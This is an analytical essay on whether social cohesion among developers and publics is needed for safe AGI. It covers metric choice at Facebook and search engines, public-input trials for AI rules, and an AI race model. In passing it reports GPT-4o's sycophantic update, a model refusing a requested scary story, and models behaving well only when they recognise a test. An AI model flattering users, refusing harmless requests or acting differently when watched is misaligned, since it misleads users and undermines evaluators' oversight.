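Kamyshev could reply to most of this that the members of a junta may care about one another, but they give little or no weight to the people they intend to rule. If the group that has to be cohesive includes everyone the AGI will affect, a tight clique doesn't meet the requirement.

This is a good answer to the worry about coups by selfish people, but a less convincing one to *Bowling for Fascism*. In that study, both exclusive clubs and open ones, such as chess clubs, predicted faster entry into the Nazi party, even though the open clubs brought different kinds of people together and might have been expected to protect their towns. The estimated effect was somewhat larger for exclusive clubs, but in most comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. Mixing with a wider range of people is not the same as caring about everybody,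 but it is one of the few signs of wider concern that anyone could have observed at the time.

The reply also does little to address groupthink. Kennedy's advisers could have cared deeply about every American and still have misjudged the Bay of Pigs, because groupthink affects what people believe will happen rather than what they want. Good intentions may even make groupthink worse if people who are sure they mean well find it harder to take critics seriously. A group could also seize power because it sincerely believed everyone would be better off under its rule.

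The reply also has a drawback, because the more the definition depends on concern for everyone, the less the argument depends on cohesion among developers. In the example of the two factions, people who disliked each other still chose well if they cared enough about their users. If this wide concern is what leads to good choices, a quarrelsome team that has it may be safer than a harmonious team that lacks it.

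### Can anyone tell whether a group cares?

Kamyshev says in *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6* that even measuring social cohesion correctly would help leaders preserve it. But he adds that this requires leaders who care about the nation's well-being, and that the lack of such leaders is part of the problem. Outsiders deciding whom to trust with AGI have a similar difficulty, because a group planning a coup would also claim to care about humanity.

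What people give up is better evidence than what they say. Suppose a company would lose $1 million by delaying a release, and believes the delay would spare the public $10 million of harm. If it gives the public's losses a weight of *a* compared with its own, it will delay when

10a > 1, which means a > 0.1.

A delay therefore suggests that the company gives the public at least a tenth of the weight it gives itself. But if the delay also saves the company $600,000 in fines and bad publicity, the threshold falls to 0.04. If it saves more than $1 million, even a company that gives the public no weight will delay. To infer the weight from a delay, an observer would have to know what the company expected to happen and what else it had to gain, and companies seldom publish either.

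Past sacrifices may also be a poor guide to what people will do with AGI. Someone who intends to seize power has good reason to behave well until nobody can stop them, just as a model has reason to behave well when it recognizes a test. The best evidence would come from seeing how the group acts when nobody can stop it, but with AGI it would be reckless to wait for that.

Even perfect evidence that people care would not fully answer the objection, because caring people make mistakes and their successors may care less. However, the objection does not refute the claim that safe AGI requires cohesion, since something can be both necessary and dangerous. It is stronger against the claim that cohesion merely helps, because making a group closer could do more harm than good if the group has a domineering leader or bad aims.

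A developer that really cared about everyone would want to know when it was wrong, so it would have a reason to protect employees who disagree and to let independent evaluators publish what they find. It is useful for the public to demand both from any developer, because they help catch honest mistakes and make it harder for a developer that doesn't care to hide what it is doing.

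## Do divided developers settle for what is easy to measure?

Kamyshev's argument holds only if division is what makes developers choose poor measures. But a developer may also choose a poor measure because it brings in money, a competitor is catching up, there is no time to find a better one, or nobody knows how to measure whether a product is good for people.

### Distrust and the army engineers

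The best historical support for his premise comes from the historian Theodore Porter (1995), who argues in *Trust in Numbers* that people turn to fixed numerical rules under pressure from outside, especially where trust is scarce. Officials can use their judgement if everyone trusts them, but if others suspect them of favouritism, they need a rule that anyone can check. Porter gives the example of tax in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). If a government just asked people to pay their fair share, they would emphasize their hardships. If it let experts decide what each person owed, people would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power. So countries have long and arcane tax codes, although nobody has found a formula for a just tax.

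His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which managed navigation and flood control. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of the book. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and asked few questions. Then the Flood Control Act of 1936 required the benefits of each flood-control project to exceed its costs. The act also funded much more construction, which attracted opponents. Electricity companies objected to power from public dams, and railroads objected to canals. They rarely won, but they made the Corps explain its methods before Congress.

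Fights between agencies did even more to produce fixed rules. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was to depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control. Each agency measured benefits in its own way, so they got contradictory answers, and the fight lasted more than a decade. In 1950 a committee of several agencies published common methods, known as the "Green Book".

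French state engineers had better theory but no such rule. Jiang and Marggraf (2021), in *The origin of cost–benefit analysis*, trace French calculations of this kind back to 1708. In 1844 the engineer Jules Dupuit worked out how to measure what a public work is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. But French administrators never adopted a standard method. Jiang and Marggraf, partly drawing on Porter, attribute this mainly to the French corps's secure monopoly, whereas American agencies had overlapping responsibilities and fought over them. French decision-makers also considered things they could not quantify, such as security and reliability. The engineers were a close group too, and *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power* attributes their collective identity to their shared training at the École Polytechnique.

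Kamyshev would expect roughly this result, in which a cohesive body with no rivals kept its discretion and a body surrounded by rivals lost it. But the case differs from his premise, because the Corps's opponents were outside it, and nothing in Porter's account suggests that its engineers disagreed with one another about what was good for the public. Even a united AI company could face the same pressure if Congress or its customers distrusted it. If Porter is right, trust between developers and everybody else matters more than trust among developers.

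The divided agencies also did not agree on a measure. The Bureau of Reclamation did not accept the Green Book's limits on counting indirect benefits. Those limits would have made its irrigation projects look worse. Kamyshev expects divided people to fall back on a number they can all accept, but these agencies fought over the number itself.

It is also unclear whether distrust made the objective worse. The 1936 Act counted benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue", which shows a wider concern than getting dams for one's own district. Porter, quoted in the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), described the Act as an attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits". Discretion also has risks. British regulators long preferred private, informal understandings, and *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science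 and Technology, gives the "mad cow" epidemic as an example of the complacency this can lead to.

Some of the American measures were bad. One method used in 1950 assumed that recreation facilities were worth twice what they cost. Suppose a dam costs $10 million and has benefits of $9.5 million, so it fails a cost-benefit test. If its planners add $1 million of picnic sites, the costs rise to $11 million and the benefits to $11.5 million, and it passes. Distrust explains why officials needed a number for recreation, but the number was poor because recreation is hard to value.

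France and the United States also differed in other ways. The French work was mostly on transport in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the American work was mostly on water in the twentieth. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of trust from the effects of these other differences.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts differently, to make its feed more about connecting with people and "less about consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site, and they did. Facebook accepted a fall in the measure that Kamyshev complains about in the hope of something better.

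It also had a business motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new measure, "meaningful social interactions", gave points for what people did with a post:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
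| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the people were. Before that adjustment, a post with 200 likes and nothing else would score 200. A post with 20 likes, 40 angry reactions and 10 long comments would score

20 + (40 × 5) + (10 × 30) = 520,

even if every comment was an insult.

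Facebook's researchers soon found that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

In spring 2020 Facebook removed part of the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics and in a few countries. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it significantly reduced "meaningful social interactions", a metric Facebook had introduced partly to improve users' well-being. The metric had become a reason to reject a change that would probably have helped users.

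*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes the best evidence for Kamyshev's premise, an argument at Facebook over the angry reaction. The company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Staff proposed giving different emotions different weights, but they disagreed about whether anger was bad. One called it a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt regimes might need it. Facebook dropped the proposal at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that caution had won by "not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Counting every emotion equally looks very much like a coordination point, because people can agree to it without agreeing on how much anger should count.

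Outside suspicion also mattered. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that a team called Common Ground warned in 2018 that its proposals would require Facebook to "take a moral stance". A presentation that summer included the line "People don't trust us". Even reducing clickbait affected conservative posts more than liberal ones, when conservatives were already accusing the company of bias. In the same month as the ranking change, Zuckerberg said that Facebook was not comfortable deciding which news sources to trust, and that outside experts would probably not solve "the objectivity problem". He chose to survey users instead (Chapman, 2018, *Facebook to let users rank 'trust' in news sources*). Facebook used the survey much as the Corps used cost–benefit ratios in Porter's account.

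However, money explains the original choice better. Nearly all of Facebook's revenue came from advertising, and its financial filings warned investors that lower engagement could seriously harm the business (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*). Common Ground described some of its ideas as "antigrowth". Haste may also have contributed, because Facebook drew up the plan in December 2017 as a quick response to the fall in engagement (Metz, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*).

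Internal deadlock is a poor explanation for Facebook's choice, because Zuckerberg could overrule everyone. When staff disagreed about a plan to reduce the influence of hyperactive users, he told them to carry it out but to cut the weighting by 80%. The two factions in the earlier example ended up with time on site because each had a veto, whereas Zuckerberg could have picked something else.

Facebook's delay in correcting the measure is harder to explain. It cut the weight of an angry reaction from five likes to four in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. Users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before. So the delay had not protected the business, although executives may have thought it did. Difficulty isn't a good explanation either, since setting one weight to zero is easy and staff had known about the problem for more than a year. The reluctance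 to judge between emotions probably did some harm here.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

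For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 8. If the thumbs ratings have weight *t* and the main signal has weight 1 − *t*, the honest answer scores 8 − 3*t* and the flattering one 6 + 2*t*. Training favours flattery once *t* is above 0.4, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

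Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update rather than hold it back because of the testers' impressions alone, and later called this "the wrong call".

The *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) puts more emphasis on commercial motives and stresses that OpenAI was under enormous pressure to justify its valuation. According to The Decoder's summary, the winning version did well in tests because users came back more often, and managers released it although the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was sycophantic. Return rates were a key measure of success. The evidence about competition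 is weaker, because the clearest example comes from October, six months after the update, when the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure.

Disagreement about values seems to have had little to do with the episode. OpenAI's model specification already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company then trained and tested the model in ways that missed this goal. Part of the explanation is that welfare is hard to measure, since a thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, not that it helped them. But flattery is not so hard to test for, and OpenAI began adding such tests to its release process straight afterward.

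Kamyshev could point out that OpenAI's users disagree with one another. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users across every culture. Relying on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is a tempting way to avoid deciding what is good for such a varied group. That might explain why OpenAI wanted the ratings, though it doesn't explain why managers overruled the testers.

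Perhaps the managers lacked a different kind of trust, namely faith in their testers' competence. Porter observes that unwritten judgement works best in tightly knit groups, and managers with more of this faith might have waited. But a manager can be very fond of a colleague and still think that a test on thousands of users is better evidence than the colleague's hunch. OpenAI responded with a rule, committing to block releases because of qualitative warnings even when the numbers look good.

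### Search engines face the same temptation

Similar engineers in the same society built both the feeds and the search engines that Kamyshev contrasts, so the society's cohesion cannot explain why the engineers chose different measures. To defend his premise, he would have to show that the search teams were more cohesive or cared more about their users, but he offers no evidence of either.

The contrast is also less sharp than he suggests. Kohavi et al. (2012) describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave people very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing judged its progress mainly by its share of searches and its revenue, so by those measures the broken version looked like a large improvement.

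The number of queries is a bad guide to search quality because people who cannot find an answer search again. Suppose someone visits ten times a month and makes two queries per visit, or 20 in all. If the results get worse and each visit takes 2.2 queries, the total rises to 22. If the person then gets fed up and visits only eight times a month, the total falls to 17.6, but a short experiment would end before that happened. Bing therefore weighs revenue against other measures, including the number of visits per user, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, a book chapter on online experiments.

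This is similar to the measure that reportedly caused OpenAI's mistake. People return to a search engine mostly because it found what they wanted last time, so counting visits works fairly well. They may return to a chatbot because it helped them or because it flattered them, and the count is the same either way. Two equally cohesive teams could use this measure, one for a search engine and one for a chatbot, and only the chatbot team would harm its users.

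Search companies also have a selfish reason to look after their users. *Focus on the Long-Term*, a paper on Google's search ads, found that people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads, so satisfying users "makes business sense". But Harry Shum, a Microsoft vice president, wrote in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that no perfect measure of user satisfaction exists, and that the choice of substitute strongly influences which results people see. By the time of *Measuring Metrics* (2016), Bing's researchers had spent more than five years improving their measures.

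Revenue and patience can therefore explain most of the difference between search engines and feeds, even if the companies behind them were equally cohesive. Cohesion might still matter when users' interests really conflict with the company's, because someone must then be willing to lose money. Search engines are a poor test of this because they profited in the long run from satisfying people.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

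Researchers could ask teams of developers to choose a measure for a small news feed, and randomly vary whether team members share political views or are opponents, whether they earn a bonus for engagement, whether they have an hour or a week, and whether they get a ready-made survey of users' well-being. Volunteers would use each feed for a month and then say whether they were glad they had used it. If Kamyshev is right, divided teams should choose worse measures even with no bonus, a week to decide and the survey. If divided teams do worse only when they lack the survey, the main problem is that well-being is hard to measure, and division makes that harder to overcome.

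A large AI company could afford this. If 50% of divided teams and 35% of united ones chose a poor measure, researchers would need about 170 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use the same teams to test the other three factors. But strangers who spend a week together differ from colleagues with careers at stake, so comparing real companies would also be useful.

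Local news sites might suit that purpose, because they exist in countries with very different levels of trust, and some are funded by advertising and others by subscriptions. Researchers could check whether sites in distrustful countries are more likely to judge articles by clicks than sites with the same source of income in more trusting countries. They would have to allow for national wealth and measure trust within each newsroom separately from readers' trust in the press. If Porter's explanation is right, readers' trust should be a better predictor of how sites judge articles than journalists' trust in each other.

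## Can divided publics agree on rules for AI?

Few Americans trust their government and only about a third trust most people, yet they agree on a good deal about how a chatbot should behave. This counts against Kamyshev's view that divided people cannot agree on what is good for users. But the trials that found this agreement mostly covered honesty and manners, and their organizers decided how much agreement was enough.

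### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic's staff chose the constitution it used to train its early Claude models. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say in technology, set out to learn what the American public would choose instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

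The organizers used Polis, a program that sorts people into opinion groups according to how they vote. It found two, one about twice as large as the other. To get into the constitution, a statement needed support in both groups, which the researchers measured by multiplying:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

Suppose 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. More than three-quarters of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would qualify.

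Most statements were not very divisive. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. The exceptions included statements that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers left out both because the two groups disagreed about them. They left out others, such as that AI should be "an ordained minister", because too few people supported them.

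They then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's, and put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and was about as good at mathematics and language.

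The effect on the models Anthropic released was much smaller. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from the trial, whose public constitution had 75. The added principle tells Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them.

### Choosing what counts as consensus

The cut-off of 0.723 came from matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, not from a view about how much support a rule should need. Anthropic's constitution had 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the public's most widely supported statements until they also had 95. They thought training was more likely to work if the two constitutions were similar in length. If Anthropic's had contained 40 ideas, the same votes would have produced a shorter public constitution with higher consensus.

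*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the trial, discloses the other judgement calls. The organizers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in pilot tests had been confused and gone off topic. Moderators cut 1,127 submitted statements to 275. Many of those removed were duplicates or nonsense, but one was a proposal to keep AI away from people with a criminal record, which is a real political opinion even if it doesn't belong in a chatbot's constitution.

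*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". This is only partly fair, because a minority large enough to form its own opinion group can block a statement, though a smaller one can't. If 5% of each group found a statement deeply offensive and everyone else agreed with it, the statement would score 0.95² = 0.90 and be included. Like ordinary preference data, the votes did not record how strongly anyone felt.

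Some of the agreement also depended on vague wording. One principle in the public constitution is to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", and another is to choose the one that is "most worthwhile". People who loathe each other's politics can vote for the same principle because they have different qualities in mind. These principles are coordination points in Kamyshev's sense, although they are much harder to measure than time on site.

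Even a clear principle can have effects its supporters may not have wanted. One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary", and the trained model refused to tell a scary story to a user who asked for one.

The principles can also conflict. One favours going along with the user's questions "without filter", and another favours the response least likely to cause harm. Participants voted on each principle separately and never ranked them against each other, and the researchers left such trade-offs to the model. Without rankings, the votes also cannot show whether a majority's preferences would form a cycle, the problem behind Arrow's theorem.

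### Advice about an abortion

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, also complain that the public's principles were too vague to guide a model. (The public constitution left out one of their examples, that AI should not give advice.) To get more precise answers, they asked a representative sample of 500 Americans about three specific, divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion.

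A chatbot interviewed each participant about what an AI should pay attention to when answering. It tried to get past slogans like "pro-choice" to what the participant cared about, and wrote this up as a "values card". Under one card, an AI answering a Christian girl considering an abortion should help her make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Under another, it should help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.

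Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser for that request. Their answers formed a *moral graph*, a network with links from each value to the ones people considered wiser. A developer could train a model to follow the values at the top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top without the researchers having to decide who was an expert.

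About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. The second figure is more interesting because fair procedures can replace cohesion only if losers accept the result. But losing had no consequences for these participants, because Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues found agreement partly by changing the question. People who disagree about whether abortion should be legal may still agree on how to talk to a girl who is considering one. This is real progress for chatbots, which only have to talk to her. But a legislature has to decide what is legal, and a rule about who may build AGI is much more like a law than like advice. The researchers acknowledge that their approach is not the best one for situations that are fundamentally about power,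 where one side wins and the other loses.

### How well OpenAI's rules match the public's views

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, to judge answers instead of principles. Each participant read 5 to 20 requests that reasonable people might want answered differently, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's model specification, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

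This measures how well people agreed with an AI's reading of the company's rules, and they may have agreed with one another less. Suppose each participant matches the AI on 80% of choices between two answers, and departs from it independently of everyone else. Two participants will then agree with each other

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the time, when tossing coins would give 50%. The AI had also learned from human preferences during its earlier training. It may have matched people partly by guessing what they would like, whatever the specification said.

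The largest gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and admitting uncertainty.

In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) analysed about 15,000 criteria that the participants had written or rated for judging answers to 986 requests. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for an answer without moral or religious commentary, while others called for Islamic context or a discussion of men's power over women. Hitzig and colleagues describe some of the differences they found as irreconcilable.

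They turned the criteria into a score and tested it on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. The score put about 75% of pairs of answers in the same order as the group's combined ranking, but it predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time.

Disagreement can easily produce a gap like this. If 60% of people prefer answer A on every request and 40% prefer answer B, a score that always favours A will match the crowd's preference every time, but individuals' preferences only 60% of the time on average. A developer that reported only how well its model matched the crowd could hide this disagreement.

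Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter list for each request, with at most four criteria that did not conflict. They say this list often reflects the participants' dominant perspectives because it keeps the highest-rated criteria. Participants who held other views still disagree, although the list no longer shows the conflict.

OpenAI said it would adopt some of the public's changes in the next version of its specification. The AI news site LLMBase reports that the company clarified its position on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt two proposals that participants supported, which were to allow erotica and to allow political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI had a sensible reason to hesitate over tailored political content, because participants judged one answer at a time and had little reason to consider what would happen if someone used the model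 to manipulate millions of voters.

Still, OpenAI adopted the public's view only when it passed the company's internal review. The company says that changes to rules higher in its hierarchy are less likely to succeed, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It published the changes to the written rules without a test of whether they changed how any released model behaves.

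### The Habermas machine

These trials combined opinions that people had mostly formed alone. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to help groups reach a shared position in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called their system the Habermas machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on public debate. It works like this:

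1. The members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a draft.
5. The members criticize the selected draft, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised one.

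More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after using the machine. Successful statements included the dissenters' points while respecting the majority's position. The findings were replicated in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

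This is better evidence about division than a single round of voting, because people's own views moved closer together. But they discussed British public policy, not rules for AI, and no law or deployed model depended on what they decided. A whole group may also endorse a statement that each member can interpret differently.

Whoever trains the machine can influence the compromise, because it chooses which drafts people see. This matters if it is used to write rules for AGI. If an AI company supplied the machine for a discussion about limiting AI companies, a distrustful public would have good reason to object. An independent body could run it instead, but people would then have to trust that body.

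### Fake advertisements in Taiwan

Only one of these exercises, in Taiwan, led directly to legislation. Scammers there were using AI to make fake videos of celebrities giving investment advice. In March 2024, when Audrey Tang was digital minister, the government held an online citizens' assembly on the problem. Tang says in *Communal AI for a Plural World* that the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, then chose 447 of the volunteers so that the group resembled the whole population.

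Participants met in groups of ten, and an idea advanced only if it had enough support within a group. One group wanted platforms to label every advertisement as a probable scam until someone had signed for it. Another wanted Facebook to repay the full losses of anyone cheated by an unsigned advertisement. A third proposed slowing connections to foreign platforms that ignored the rules. Language models helped combine the ideas, and experts answered questions about whether they would work. More than 85% of participants backed the final package, and Tang says the others could live with it.

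Parliament passed two laws within months, and Tang reports that the fake advertisements had virtually disappeared by 2025. The assembly had far larger consequences than the companies' trials, though it did not change an AI model. Its subject was also unusually easy, because Tang says any member of parliament who opposed the package would have looked "pro-fraud", and the package burdened scammers and large foreign platforms, which had no seats in the assembly. A rule for AGI might instead burden half the electorate, or the government itself.

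Tang also credits more than a hundred collaborative meetings with raising trust in Taiwan's presidency from 9% in 2014 to over 70% in 2020. If Tang is right, good procedures could create some of the trust they need. But Taiwan elected a different president in 2016 and handled the start of the COVID-19 pandemic well in 2020, so it is hard to tell how much the meetings contributed.

Tang argues in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a few researchers at private companies cannot decide what "aligned" means for everyone, because societies differ too much and the right answer depends on local circumstances. Tang compares them to the social media staff who wrote global rules for billions of posts, and whose systems failed to stop military disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar. Tang's example of a better approach is Community Notes on X, where volunteers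 write corrections to posts and a correction appears only if people with differing views rate it helpful.

For AI, Tang wants companies to publish their specifications and have models cite the clause behind an answer. Tang also wants users to be able to take their data to a competitor, and communities to have assistants that follow local norms. Like the patchwork that Leibo and colleagues describe, this plan would work for choices that communities can make separately, but it would do less to restrain a dangerous AGI. Tang says the leading AI companies "must move first", so the plan begins with the most powerful participants giving up some of their power, and it is not obvious why they would.

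### Differences between countries

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), the largest cross-national study of this kind, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer. But the preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than in a group of mostly Latin American ones.

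The players were volunteers who found the website, so they don't represent their countries. The pattern is still encouraging if safety only requires people to agree on which outcomes are worst, but less so if we want an AGI to decide whose interests come first.

Existing models also reflect some cultures' values more closely than others. A chart that AI Frontiers reproduces shows that the more a country's culture differs from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers about values resemble those of the country's people. OpenAI's study may understate cultural differences, because its participants had to be able to read English, and English readers in Japan or Chile may well have more in common with Californians than their neighbours do.

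### Would the agreement survive a question about power?

One principle in the public constitution favours the response least likely to "control, rule, or lead humans", and another concerns threats to humanity. So Americans in both opinion groups broadly agree that AI should not rule or destroy them, which is a large part of what a modest standard of safety for AGI requires.

They did not settle which humans should control the AI. Two of the researchers' own starting statements, that AI should be obedient to the user and that it should act in support of democracy, came closer to that subject, but neither is among the final 75 principles. Both may have only just missed the cut-off, but it is striking that a general endorsement of democracy did not get in when "most worthwhile" did.

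Huang and colleagues say their trial did not cover public input into how AI companies are organized and governed. OpenAI has written that deciding which values AI should ultimately embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input", but in its own study it kept the final decision for itself.

Agreement about power is probably harder to reach, because almost everyone benefits from a rule that makes chatbots honest, while a rule about who controls AGI gives power to some people and takes it from others. Suppose that before an election, 90% of each of two parties' supporters think the government should be able to shut down any AGI. That rule scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which would easily have put it in the public constitution. Then one party wins, and support among the losers falls to 50%. The same rule now scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

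Researchers could test this with an inexpensive survey. They could ask a random half of respondents whether a president they had voted for should have the power to shut down AGI, and ask the other half about a president they had voted against. They could also ask people in the United States and China whether international inspectors should be allowed into data centres, including their own country's. If support stayed high, it would be strong evidence that divided publics can agree on the rules that matter most. If support fell sharply, researchers could ask again about a shutdown authority that neither side controlled. If support then recovered, it would suggest that agreement depends more on having a trusted institution than on people caring about each other.

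The researchers should also measure how much participants trust one another, which the published results of these trials did not report. The American results show that people in a fairly distrustful country can agree on many rules for chatbots, but without a comparison nobody knows whether a more trusting public would have agreed on more.

A harder test would make the result binding. A company could promise in advance to adopt any rule that reached a certain level of consensus, even one that limited its own power. Parties, businesses and foreign governments would then have a reason to campaign for the rules they wanted, and perhaps to pack the vote with their supporters. The existing trials were probably calm partly because little depended on their results.

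## Can rivals and divided countries still restrain a dangerous technology?

Developers could agree on an excellent objective for AGI and still build a dangerous system, because safety work takes time and a competitor might finish first. Division can therefore lead to disaster even if nobody chooses a bad objective, and division between companies or countries matters more here than division within them. Enemies have restrained dangerous technologies together before, but they had substitutes for trust that mostly don't exist yet for AI.

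### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams racing to make the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a weak team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

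| Outcome | Worth to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| Another team wins and its AI works | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity (*e*) is how much a team minds another team winning. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it might have won anyway, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n* on average. Nobody gains by changing *s* when these two effects are equal:

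s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n).

(If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.)

With two teams and μ = 0.5, high enmity of *e* = 1 gives s = 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. Low enmity of *e* = 0.3 gives s = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, and the chance of disaster falls to 17%. If *e* is 0.25 or less, both teams take every precaution.

Low enmity resembles cohesion in Kamyshev's sense, where people count each other's gains as partly their own, but it has to exist between competitors. Two companies full of devoted colleagues could still have an enmity of 1 toward each other. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

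But teams can also have low enmity without being friendly. Suppose a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and *w* to the loser, and each of the two teams gives the other's payoff a weight of *a*. Winning is then worth 1 + *aw* to a team and losing is worth *w* + *a*. If we rescale these so that winning is worth 1, enmity is

e = (1 − a)(1 − w)/(1 + aw).

When the loser gets nothing, the teams need *a* = 0.75, a lot of concern for a competitor, to bring enmity down to the safe level of 0.25. Selfish teams with *a* = 0 can reach the same level if the loser gets three-quarters as much as the winner. If *a* is 0.5 and the loser gets half as much as the winner, enmity is only 0.2. So a binding agreement to share the profits could achieve much of what friendship would, provided that the winner couldn't use its AI to break the agreement.

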